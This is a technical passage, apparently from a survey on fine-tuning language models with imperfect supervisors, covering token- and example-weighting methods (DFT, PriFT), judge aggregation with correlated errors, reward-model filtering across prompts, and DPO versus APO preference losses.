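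A large network can classify every training image correctly, so it does not have to get some examples wrong to get others right. It can still lower its loss by increasing the size of its parameters, which makes its predictions more confident. As the parameters grow, the examples nearest the boundary between the classes account for most of the loss. Theorists had already proved that in simple linear networks the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples, and this position depends on where the examples lie, not on their importance weights. Consistent with this account, penalising large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but does not limit parameter size, did not.

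Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal theory of why the effect of importance weights shrinks as training proceeds. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still affect how well a model generalises when training stops after a limited number of steps. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) traces the problem to the usual classification loss, which falls exponentially as confidence rises. With a loss that falls more slowly, as a power of confidence, the final boundary does depend on the weights, and the same change helped neural networks cope with a shift between training and test data. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, showed that even methods that keep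 recalculating the weights during training leave very large models close to where unweighted training would.

Developers usually stop training language models long before this point. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weights still affected its predictions for more than 100 passes over the data, but developers typically fine-tuned it for only three or four. Many fine-tuning experiments on newer models make a single pass. Weights should therefore matter in ordinary SFT, but a developer who repeats a small dataset many times cannot rely on a weight of 0.05 to neutralise a bad answer. Removing examples has a more lasting effect. In the cat and dog experiments, leaving out part of one class changed the final predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the change.

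### Weights learned from a clean dataset

Before language models became the main concern, researchers tried to learn the weights instead of deriving them from a formula. The best-known method, from Ren and colleagues' *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018), uses a small set of examples with trusted labels. At each step, it works out how the weights on the current training examples would affect the loss on the trusted set. If a trial step changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta \sum_i w_i \nabla L_i(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, then

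$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{clean}}(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta')^\top \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

An example gains weight when its gradient points in the same direction as the trusted set's, because learning from it then also lowers the trusted loss. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a later version, introduced by Shu and colleagues in 2019, that learns a function from an example's loss to its weight. Because this function is learned using the trusted set, the developer no longer has to assume that high-loss examples deserve more or less weight. But a function of the loss alone still gives the mistyped medicine dose and the new guideline the same weight when their losses are equal.

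The main strength of these methods is that they judge an example by evidence from outside the model, but this requires someone to supply trusted answers for the situations that matter. *DRIVE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that no such set is available and uses losses instead. Across examples, its loss-based estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with estimates from a validation set. Early in training, the method favours examples with a low loss under the original model, to limit forgetting. Later, it favours examples with a high loss under the current model, to learn the new task.

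### Weighting individual tokens

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 give a separate weight to every token of the supervisor's answer. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), from Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, starts by rewriting SFT as if the model were learning from its own answers:

$$\nabla \log \pi(y_s \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y_s]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

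In this form, SFT gives a reward of $1/\pi(y_s \mid x)$ for reproducing the supervisor's answer exactly and nothing for any other answer. The reward is 2 for an answer the model would write half the time and 100 for one it would write 1% of the time. Wu and colleagues argue that these large rewards for unlikely answers make training unstable and hurt generalisation. However, the rarity of these answers exactly cancels the size of their rewards, so the equation is a way of looking at SFT and does not prove that SFT is mistaken.

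DFT removes the factor by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability, which it treats as a constant. If that probability is $p$, the update follows $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$, so DFT raises the probability itself instead of its logarithm. A token with a probability of 90% gets a weight of 0.9, and one with 8% gets 0.08.

The change took one line of code and greatly improved results on mathematics. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. Weighting whole answers by their probability gave only 15.8%, because the probability of a long answer is so small that the model learns almost nothing. On factual questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues explain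 that DFT tends to reinforce the model's existing predictions, which does not help when the model lacks the facts.

Another of their experiments suggests that DFT's gains do not come from filtering out bad answers. They sampled four answers to each of 100,000 problems from the model itself and used a verifier to keep only those with correct final answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers reached 24.0%, and DFT reached 35.4%. After DFT, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and common words such as "the" and "let", so part of the benefit may come from not forcing the model to copy the supervisor's phrasing.

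*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared several losses on eight models and 27 benchmarks. Losses that give less weight to unlikely tokens worked best where the model was strong, and ordinary SFT worked best where it was weak. In between, no single loss was consistently best. This pattern fits both the mathematics and the factual results.

DFT has a further problem because its weights come from the model being trained. A token that starts out likely gets a large weight, which makes it more likely and increases its weight again. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, observed this in a model trained on medical questions, where initially favoured tokens approached certainty and the least favoured approached zero. Their method, PriFT, takes the probabilities from a frozen copy of the original model. One version uses them directly as weights. Another, PriFT-mass,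 keeps a token if it and the tokens no more likely than it together hold at least half of the frozen model's probability, and drops it otherwise. These are the averages over five mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | Accuracy per attempt | Problems solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 64.1% |
| SFT | 23.5% | 55.5% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% |
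| PriFT, probability weights | 39.7% | 68.6% |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7% | 69.6% |

DFT made the model more accurate per attempt but reduced the range of problems it could solve, whereas freezing the weights improved both. Adding a KL penalty to DFT, as *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* proposes, recovered part of the lost range, and the model solved 60.9% of problems at least once. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a related method that weights each token by its current probability divided by its probability under a reference model, with limits of 0.2 and 1.8. If the reference is the starting model, this ratio also grows for tokens that training has already made more likely.

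*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives what a model trained with such weights converges to. Suppose that in some context the supervisor writes token A 60% of the time and token B 40%. If each DFT update reaches its optimum, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.5 every time. A model that starts with the two equally likely gives A 98% after ten updates, and eventually 100%. If the weights are instead computed from the frozen original model, the optimum is proportional to the supervisor's probability times the frozen model's. If the frozen model gives A 20% and B 80%, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the trained model gives A only 27%, because the frozen model's preference for B is stronger than the supervisor's preference for A.

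In this theory, DFT converges on the supervisor's most common token even if the model initially gave it a low probability. This seems to contradict what Wang and colleagues observed, but real updates do not reach the optimum. When a token with a weight near zero appears in the data, its probability barely changes, and updates on other tokens can lower it between appearances.

### Do these weights measure quality?

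PriFT's weights measure how well an answer fits the model, not how good the answer is. Wang and colleagues found that a larger mathematics model gave no improvement as the reference for a smaller one, though a stronger reference should produce better weights if they measured quality. Good fit is also not always useful. When they trained a Llama model on 10,000 medical questions using only the half of the tokens to which the frozen model assigned the lowest probabilities, average accuracy rose from 31.4% to 35.7%. Using only the half with the highest probabilities lowered it to 30.6%.

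Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning adds information about the outcome. Hu and colleagues show the frozen model the correct final answer $c$ while it calculates the weights, but hide $c$ from the model in training. By Bayes' rule, the weight on token $y_t$ is

$$\pi_0(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) = \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \frac{\pi_0(c \mid x, y_{\le t})}{\pi_0(c \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the frozen model and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. The first factor is PriFT's weight. The second is greater than one if the token makes the correct answer more likely in the frozen model's estimation. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 10,000 mathematics solutions, accuracy per attempt was 42.7%, compared with 38.7% for PriFT and 33.9% for SFT. On a newer 8-billion-parameter model, the basic method scored 47.8%, slightly below PriFT's 48.6%, and a variant that trained only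 on tokens with above-average weights reached 49.7%. For programming, describing the intended algorithm to the frozen model worked better than showing it the full solution, which could raise the weights of tokens simply because they appeared in the code.

Wen and colleagues' Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning weights whole answers, and it works in the opposite direction from DFT by giving a demonstration more weight when the model usually fails the problem. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 11 of 30 problems at least once in 16 attempts on each of the 2024 and 2025 editions of a mathematics competition, compared with 8 after SFT. A smaller model scored 20.7% on difficult science questions with these weights and 15.2% with random weights that had the same average, so the gain did not come merely from smaller updates. The two methods can both help because they compare different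 things. A model may fail a problem but still assign high probability to most tokens of the correct solution.

Wen and colleagues' method assumes that demonstrations are correct, so it gives a wrong demonstration the full weight of 1 when the model always fails the problem.

The medicine dose from the discussion of self-paced learning shows how the methods differ. Suppose the dose is a single token, and the model gives both the mistyped dose and the correct new one a probability of 8%. It therefore answers correctly 8% of the time. The gap-based weight in the last row uses a verifier that has the new dose, with $\beta = 1$:

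| Method | Weight on the mistyped dose | Weight on the correct new dose |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 |
| DFT at the start of training; PriFT with probability weights | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning, on average | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning, shown the correct dose | Probably near 0 | Probably near 1 |
| $\exp(g/\beta)$ | 0.92 | 2.51 |

Only the last two rows separate the error from the guideline, and both require someone to know the right dose beforehand. The source of that knowledge also matters. For mathematics, Hu and colleagues extract the final answer from the worked solution. Doing the same with the supervisor's medical answers would give the frozen model the mistyped dose as the correct one, and the error would get a weight near 1.

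## How can a supervisor's quality be estimated, and is accuracy the right target?

A developer cannot tell the mistyped dose from the new guideline by looking at the training loss, so they need other evidence. They can compare supervisors' answers with one another, examine each supervisor's record across many situations, score the answers with a reward model, or have a trusted person check a few of them. All of these except the trusted checks can fail when supervisors share a mistake. Accuracy is also an imperfect target, because a student may learn some of its supervisor's errors and not others.

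### Agreement between supervisors

When several supervisors judge the same answers, their pattern of agreement is evidence of each one's accuracy, even if nobody knows the correct judgements. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed this idea for patient records, which contain measurement errors, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*.

Their model gives each judge $j$ a table of error rates, in which $C^{(j)}_{k,\ell}$ is the probability that the judge gives label $\ell$ when the true label is $k$. It assumes that judges err independently once the true label is fixed. The method then alternates between two steps. The first takes the current error rates and calculates how probable each true label is for answer $i$:

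$$p_i(k) \propto P(k) \prod_j C^{(j)}_{k,\,\ell_{ij}}$$

Here $P(k)$ is the share of answers whose true label is $k$, and $\ell_{ij}$ is the label judge $j$ gave. The second step treats these probabilities as fractional labels and recalculates the error rates and $P(k)$ from them. The procedure, known as expectation–maximisation (EM), repeats until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose judges A, B and C each mark ten medical answers as right or wrong. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that each judge has a single accuracy and that right and wrong answers are equally common.

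| Votes | Number of answers | Probability that the majority is correct, first round |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 5 | 99.5% |
| A and B agree, C differs | 3 | 97% |
| A and C agree, B differs | 1 | 70% |
| B and C agree, A differs | 1 | 70% |

The estimate starts with a majority vote. A and B each agree with the majority on nine of the ten answers and C on seven, so their initial accuracies are 90%, 90% and 70%. When A and B outvote C, the odds that they are right are $\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7}$, or about 35 to 1. When C sides with one of them, A and B cancel out, so C's answer has a 70% chance of being right. The second step then lowers the accuracies to 89%, 89% and 65%, and further rounds lower C's to 63%.

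The agreement rates alone determine these numbers. If judges A and B have accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$, they agree with probability $(1 + ab)/2$, where $a = 2p_A - 1$ and $b = 2p_B - 1$. A and B agree on 80% of the answers, so $ab = 0.6$. C agrees with each of them on 60%, so $ac = bc = 0.2$. Solving these equations gives $a = b = 0.77$ and $c = 0.26$, or accuracies of 89%, 89% and 63%. The equations also hold if all three signs are reversed, which would make every judge wrong more often than right. Starting from the majority vote assumes that this is not the case.

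Suppose instead that A and B both learned an outdated guideline and C is right every time. A and B are both wrong on three answers, and each is wrong alone on one more, so each has an accuracy of 60%. The table of votes is the same, so the method still rates C as the worst of the three judges. On the three answers affected by the guideline, it gives the wrong verdict a probability of 97%.

Language models often share errors like this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge what one sentence implies about another, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. If $k$ judges make errors with an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth

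$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The correlation on the main dataset was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2, and at that correlation no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time.

The panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent judges. Across the datasets tested, Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. On a benchmark where judges choose the better of two answers, as they do for preference training, the nine judges were again worth about two independent ones.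 People also disagree on some of the sentence items, so a "wrong" verdict there may be a defensible minority reading. The panel also included models as old as GPT-4o, and newer ones may err differently.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) traces such correlations to overlapping training data, shared architectures and reused prompts, and explicitly models the dependence between judges. Modeling the dependence can stop a method from counting two copies of one opinion as two opinions, but it can't resolve the example above, where the same votes fit two different sets of correct answers.

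In the simple version, two judges' accuracies can't be estimated from how often they agree, even if the judges are independent, because one rate is not enough to solve for two unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from two language models this way, but used 400 human labels to set the initial error rates.

### A supervisor's record across situations

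Dawid and Skene's error rates describe a judge's overall reliability, but adapting training to each example requires estimates of how reliable a supervisor is on that example. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, in which a judge of ability $\alpha$ is right about an item with probability $\sigma(\alpha\beta)$, and a larger $\beta$ means an easier item. Accuracy therefore varies by item, but the judge with the highest ability is the most accurate on every item with positive $\beta$, so the model cannot represent one supervisor being better at medicine and another at programming.

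Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, make room for this by describing skills with vectors. Their method, ILEED, learns from demonstrators, people or programs that choose an action in each situation, or state. A vector $f(s)$ represents the skills that state $s$ requires, and a vector $\omega_i$ the skills that demonstrator $i$ has. The demonstrator's expertise in that state is

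$$\rho_i(s) = \sigma\big(f(s)^\top \omega_i\big)$$

With $\omega_i = (2, -2)$, a demonstrator has an expertise of 88% in a state that needs only the first skill, $f(s) = (1, 0)$, and 12% in one that needs only the second. When there is a fixed list of actions $\mathcal{A}$, ILEED assumes that the demonstrator mixes the best policy $\pi^*$ with random choice:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

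Training adjusts the learner's policy $\pi$, which is used in place of $\pi^*$, and both sets of vectors to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Nobody has to rate the demonstrators, but the data must record which demonstrator took each action.

Differentiating the log of this probability shows that ILEED is a form of example weighting. The push towards a recorded action has the weight

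$$\frac{\rho_i(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\rho_i(s)\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-\rho_i(s))/|\mathcal{A}|}$$

which is the estimated probability that the demonstrator chose the action through skill and not by chance. If the learner currently gives four actions 25% each, the weight equals the expertise. If it gives the recorded action 90%, the weight for the demonstrator with 12% expertise rises to 33%. ILEED's weights therefore depend partly on what the learner already does, as DFT's do.

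ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. These results are limited evidence for expertise that varies by state, because Beliaev and colleagues used a single expertise value per demonstrator in all but the last experiment. They did so because letting it vary by state had not improved performance. One of those single-value experiments used chess endgames from players of different strengths. Without access to the players' ratings, ILEED ranked five rating groups correctly, with estimated expertise rising from 0.921 to 0.933.

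In the last experiment, an agent had to complete three simulated tasks in a row, each requiring different skills, and each of three demonstrators had mastered only one task. When the demonstrators acted almost at random on the other two, the best of them averaged a reward of 0.44, while ILEED averaged 0.70 by combining what each did well. When they acted correctly half the time on their weaker tasks, the best demonstrator averaged 0.90 and ILEED 0.86. Estimating expertise by state therefore helped when each demonstrator's skill varied widely across tasks, but slightly reduced the reward when it varied less.

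ILEED treats mistakes as random, so, like Dawid and Skene's method, it can miss mistakes that demonstrators share. If four of five demonstrators take the same wrong turn, ILEED fits the recorded actions best by learning a policy that also takes it and giving the fifth demonstrator a low expertise estimate.

Labels from outside can correct this. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) ask labellers for a confidence score $r$, the probability that a recorded action came from an optimal demonstrator. People can often judge actions they couldn't perform themselves, as basketball fans do. Bayes' rule turns the score into an importance weight $r/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the average score. If a third of the data is optimal ($\alpha = 1/3$), an action with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.7 and one with a score of 0.1 gets 0.3. Only some of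 the data needs scores. The method, called 2IWIL, first trains a classifier to predict the missing scores, then uses the weights in imitation learning.

On most of the simulated robots tested, 2IWIL with scores on 20% of the demonstrations clearly outperformed imitation of the same data without scores. A classifier trained beforehand stood in for the labellers and supplied the scores. Adding random noise to the scores did little harm on a four-legged robot. But random noise tends to average out, so labellers who consistently overrate the same mistake would be a harder test.

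A rough ranking is easier to collect than a probability. Zhang, Cao and colleagues used rankings of just 5% of the recorded trajectories in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021). Their method, CAIL, learns a weight for every state-action pair. Like Ren and colleagues' reweighting method, it takes a trial training step and checks how the weights affected performance on trusted data. CAIL measures this performance by whether the learner's inferred reward function puts the ranked trajectories in the right order.

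CAIL had the highest average return in all four environments, but its lead over the next-best method was statistically significant in only two, a simulated reaching task and a real robot arm. When Zhang and colleagues removed all optimal demonstrations from the four-legged robot's data, the lead there became significant too. A ranking can thus identify the useful parts of a dataset even when every supervisor is flawed.

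### What a reward model's scores can compare

Language-model developers more often rely on a reward model, which can score any answer without a second supervisor or a named demonstrator. But preferences between answers to the same prompt determine only the gaps between those answers' scores, not how scores compare across prompts. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding any constant $c(x)$ to all the scores for a prompt $x$ leaves the likelihood of every preference unchanged, however many pairs the dataset contains. If the answers to one prompt score 6 and 5 and those to another score 4 and 2, a model that gave the second pair 7 and 5 would fit the preferences equally well, but the highest-scoring answer in the pool would then come from the second prompt instead of the first.

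This matters whenever a developer filters a dataset by keeping the highest scores. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how well reward models do this filtering. They trained matched models on human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, with four answers to each of 5,239 prompts. One model learned both the differences between answers to a prompt and the average rating for that prompt, while another learned only the differences. Each then chose 30% of the answers to 1,123 new prompts.

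At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained only on differences ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately than the model also trained on averages (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers it selected from the pool were rated 0.118 points lower on average. A smaller pair of models showed the same reversal. Training on averages shuffled between prompts also led to worse selections, so the benefit came from the correct averages and not just from having a second target.

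Most benchmarks for reward models measure accuracy within prompts, so they can rank two models in the wrong order for this use. A score threshold also may not transfer to new data. For five of six public reward models, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one part of a dataset kept between 46% and 60% in a related dataset.

Preferences don't determine the constant $c(x)$, but it may still be meaningful in a trained model. All six models selected answers with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, well above the 2.83 expected from random choice. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt, the selected answers' average ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for every model. The subtraction didn't change any ranking within a prompt, so the drop came entirely from choosing among prompts. The raw scores had been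 higher for prompts with generally good answers, and the subtraction removed that difference.

The quality gap makes the same kind of subtraction, using the average score of the trained model's own answers. *Poolwise* measures how good the selected answers are, not how much a student gains from them, so it does not show that the gap is a bad guide. Suppose a model's own answers average 3.8 on an easy question and 1.5 on a hard one. Training on a supervisor's answer that scores 3.6 on the easy question would make the model worse, while training on one that scores 2.5 on the hard question would help. Selecting by score favors the easy question's answer, while selecting by gap favors the hard one's. In a preliminary comparison, models fine-tuned on data chosen with and without the subtraction did not differ detectably, so it is still unclear which rule is better for training.

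Subtraction also removes only errors that affect all answers to a prompt equally. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, a long answer from the supervisor keeps that advantage over the student's shorter ones.

### Errors that the student does not learn

All these estimators are meant to measure how good a supervisor's answers are. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) question whether that is the right target for training a student. The nine teachers' correct answers helped a student to different degrees, which suggests that it may not be.

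Two supervisors with the same average error can leave a student with very different amounts of error. For example, a student that can only fit straight lines will remove most of the error from labels that vary evenly above and below the correct line. But if the labels follow a line with the wrong slope, the student will copy the mistake exactly.

In the mathematical version, $f$ is the correct answer as a function of the input, and a supervisor gives $f + e$. The student learns the function closest to these labels among those it can represent, where distance is mean squared error. The error then splits into a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that the student can represent and a part $e_{\text{out}}$ at right angles to it:

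$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2$$

$A$ is the error that would remain after training on perfect labels, because the student cannot represent $f$ exactly. The student replaces the supervisor's $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$ with its own limitation $A$, and it does better than the supervisor when the first is larger. With $A = 2$, two sets of supervisors with the same average error can have opposite effects:

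| | Error the student can represent | Error it cannot represent | Supervisors' error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Second set | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The student does better than the first set of supervisors and worse than the second, even though a perfect estimate of accuracy would give both sets the same score.

The best way to combine supervisors also depends on how much of each one's error the student can represent. Suppose supervisor 1 has an error of 10, of which the student can represent 1, and supervisor 2 has an error of 4, all of which the student can represent. If their errors are uncorrelated, the most accurate mixture of their labels gives supervisor 1 a weight of 29%. The best mixture for the student gives supervisor 1 a weight of 80%, which lowers the student's error above the floor $A$ from 2.1 to 0.8. Li and Cai prove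 that, on this measure, weighting by accuracy can be worse than the best weighting by an arbitrarily large factor.

How much this matters depends on how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out. If the student can represent every function and fits the labels completely, $A$ is zero and its error equals the supervisor's, so accuracy is the right target. A large language model could represent almost any supervisor's mistakes, but a single pass through the data may not teach it all of them. It seems more likely to learn mistakes that follow a simple, repeated rule than isolated ones, although the theorem does not establish this for language models.

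### Why a few clean labels are necessary

A developer can't measure $e_{\text{in}}$ without knowing $f$. Collecting more questions without correct answers doesn't help, even if every supervisor answers all of them and the developer trains a student on each supervisor's answers. Li and Cai show this with an input of three coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to 1 or −1. The first supervisor answers $2u + z + v$ and the second $-2u + z - v$. The student can use only $u$ and $z$, so it learns $2u + z$ from the first and $-2u + z$ from the second.

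The correct answer could be $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ or $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$, and the developer would have seen the same thing in both cases. If the first supervisor's labels have weight $w$ and the second's $1 - w$, the student's coefficient on $u$ is $2(2w - 1)$. This should be $\tfrac{1}{2}$ in the first case and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ in the second, so the best weight on the first supervisor is 5/8 or 3/8, respectively. Choosing the wrong one adds 1 to the student's error. Equal weights add 0.25 in both cases, and no method can guarantee less without access to correct answers.

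The same problem arose with judges A, B and C, whose votes fit two possible sets of correct answers. In general, if we add a function to $f$ and subtract the same function from every supervisor's error, all their answers stay the same. Disagreements between supervisors therefore show how their errors differ, but cannot reveal an error they all share.

Clean labels, meaning correct answers from a trusted source, provide the missing information, and it may not take many. In the coin example, the unknown is one number, the average of the correct answer times $u$, which is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ or $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. With $m$ supervisors, choosing the weights requires at most $m - 1$ such numbers, however complicated the student is. Estimating them from $n$ randomly chosen clean labels adds an expected error of no more than

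$$\frac{v_0^2\,(m-1)}{n}$$

where $v_0^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared label for any input. For five supervisors, 200 labels and $v_0^2 = 1$, that is 0.02. Knowing exactly how the supervisors were trained can reduce the number of labels needed, but this information is not available for typical language-model supervisors.

A clean label is most useful where plausible accounts of the supervisors disagree. For the three judges, a doctor could check one of the answers on which A and B outvoted C. If Dawid and Skene's estimates were right, C would be correct on only about 3% of these answers, so finding that the doctor agreed with C would be strong evidence of an error shared by A and B. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) recommends that a developer with few labels use them to calibrate every judge rather than to select a smaller panel.

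Li and Cai's results assume squared loss and a linear student that learns from every supervisor in the same way. SFT and DPO use other losses, and fine-tuning a language model fits the theory only when a linear approximation describes it well. All the experiments are synthetic. In one, supervisors' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with their value to the student when errors pointed equally in all directions, and 0.34 when the errors had more structure. It is unknown which of these error patterns is closer to that of real supervisors.

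The theory also assigns each supervisor a single weight for all its answers. If the weights differ between medicine, programming and law, a developer has to estimate them separately for each subject, and clean labels drawn at random may miss rare subjects. For example, if one prompt in a thousand concerns medicine doses, 500 random labels have a 61% chance of including none of those prompts.

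## How should preference training change when the preferred answer is worse than the model's own?

A preference label ranks two answers without showing whether either is better than what the model already writes. When the preferred answer is worse than the model's own, a developer can use a loss that makes both answers less likely, drop the pair, or run ordinary DPO and accept whatever happens to the preferred answer's probability. Researchers have tested all three, but have mostly chosen one loss for a whole dataset, even when only some of its preferred answers were worse than the model's.

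### What DPO leaves open

For any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, let its shift be

$$h(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The shift starts at 0 and becomes positive if training makes the answer more likely than it was at the start. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call this quantity a reward, but it measures a change in likelihood, not quality. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the shifts of the chosen and rejected answers, DPO's loss is $-\log \sigma(h_w - h_l)$. Three very different results then have the same loss:

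| Result | $h_w$ | $h_l$ | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +1 | −1 | 0.13 |
| Both rise | +3 | +1 | 0.13 |
| Both fall | −1 | −3 | 0.13 |

For the pair of answers worth 8 and 6, the last row suits the model that usually writes answers worth 9, and the middle row suits the one that writes answers worth 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, a shift of 1 multiplies the probability of a whole answer by about 22,000, which for a 300-token answer requires only a 3% increase in the probability of each token.

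DPO pushes $h_w$ up and $h_l$ down with equal strength, so the chosen answer would always become more likely if the two could move independently. They can't, because both depend on the same parameters. Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $a_w - a_l$, so for a small step the log-likelihoods change in proportion to

$$\|a_w\|^2 - a_w^\top a_l \;\;\text{(chosen)}, \qquad a_w^\top a_l - \|a_l\|^2 \;\;\text{(rejected)}$$

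If $\|a_w\|^2 = 1$, $\|a_l\|^2 = 4$ and $a_w^\top a_l = 1.5$, the changes are −0.5 and −2.5. Both answers become less likely, but the loss still falls because the rejected answer drops further.

Morimura and colleagues measured these gradients for 16 continuations of "Let's talk about" by GPT-2, an early language model. The gradients were similar in size and nearly at right angles, and in that case training raises the probability of the chosen answer. However, two answers to one question usually have more in common than continuations of such an open phrase, which can be about anything. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked new pairs during training, DPO at first behaved like a loss that raises the chosen answer's probability, then for the rest of training like one that lowers it.

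Making answers less likely can harm a model when those answers are good. Geng and colleagues used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter model over answers from 32- or 14-billion-parameter models. Both answers in these pairs became less likely, and the trained models scored lower than before training. The researchers suspect that DPO taught the model to avoid good behaviour, since all the answers came from much stronger models.

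### Losses that set a direction for each answer

Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, is a family of losses that specify how each answer's likelihood should change. APO-zero is for chosen answers that are better than the model's own, and APO-down for ones that are worse:

$$L_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(h_w) + \sigma(h_l), \qquad L_{\text{down}} = \sigma(h_w) - \sigma(h_w - h_l)$$

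Let $\delta(z) = \sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$ be the slope of the logistic function. It equals 0.25 at $z = 0$ and shrinks towards zero in both directions. Differentiating each loss gives the push on each shift, where a positive number makes the answer more likely:

| Loss | Push on the chosen answer | Push on the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\sigma(h_l - h_w)$ | $-\sigma(h_l - h_w)$ |
| APO-zero | $\delta(h_w)$ | $-\delta(h_l)$ |
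| APO-down | $\delta(h_w - h_l) - \delta(h_w)$ | $-\delta(h_w - h_l)$ |

APO-zero always pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down. In APO-down, two terms act on the chosen answer. One raises it relative to the rejected answer and the other lowers it. At the start both shifts are 0, so the terms are 0.25 and −0.25 and cancel exactly. Only the rejected answer gets a push. As it falls, the term that raises the chosen answer shrinks, and the other one takes over:

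| $h_l$, with $h_w$ still at 0 | Push on the chosen answer | Push on the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.250 |
| −1 | −0.053 | −0.197 |
| −2 | −0.145 | −0.105 |
| −3 | −0.205 | −0.045 |

The downward push on the chosen answer stops when $h_w = h_l/2$, because $\delta$ has the same value at $h_w$ and $-h_w$. For example, if the rejected answer has a shift of −2, APO-down lowers the chosen answer's shift to −1 and pushes it back up if it falls further. The chosen answer loses about half as much log-likelihood as the rejected one. This calculation covers only the direct pushes. The initial push on the rejected answer can also move the chosen one through the shared parameters.

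The losses also treat badly ordered pairs differently. If training on other examples has left $h_w$ four units below $h_l$, DPO pushes with a strength of 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while APO-down pushes the rejected answer with a strength of only 0.018. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues cite a theory that weakening the push on such pairs makes training more robust, which seems plausible if the pairs often have wrong labels. But it also means that APO-down does little to correct a serious mistake.

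### Matching the loss to the dataset

To test the two losses, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues took 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and built four datasets for training Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Dataset | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | The better of two answers by other models | The worse one |
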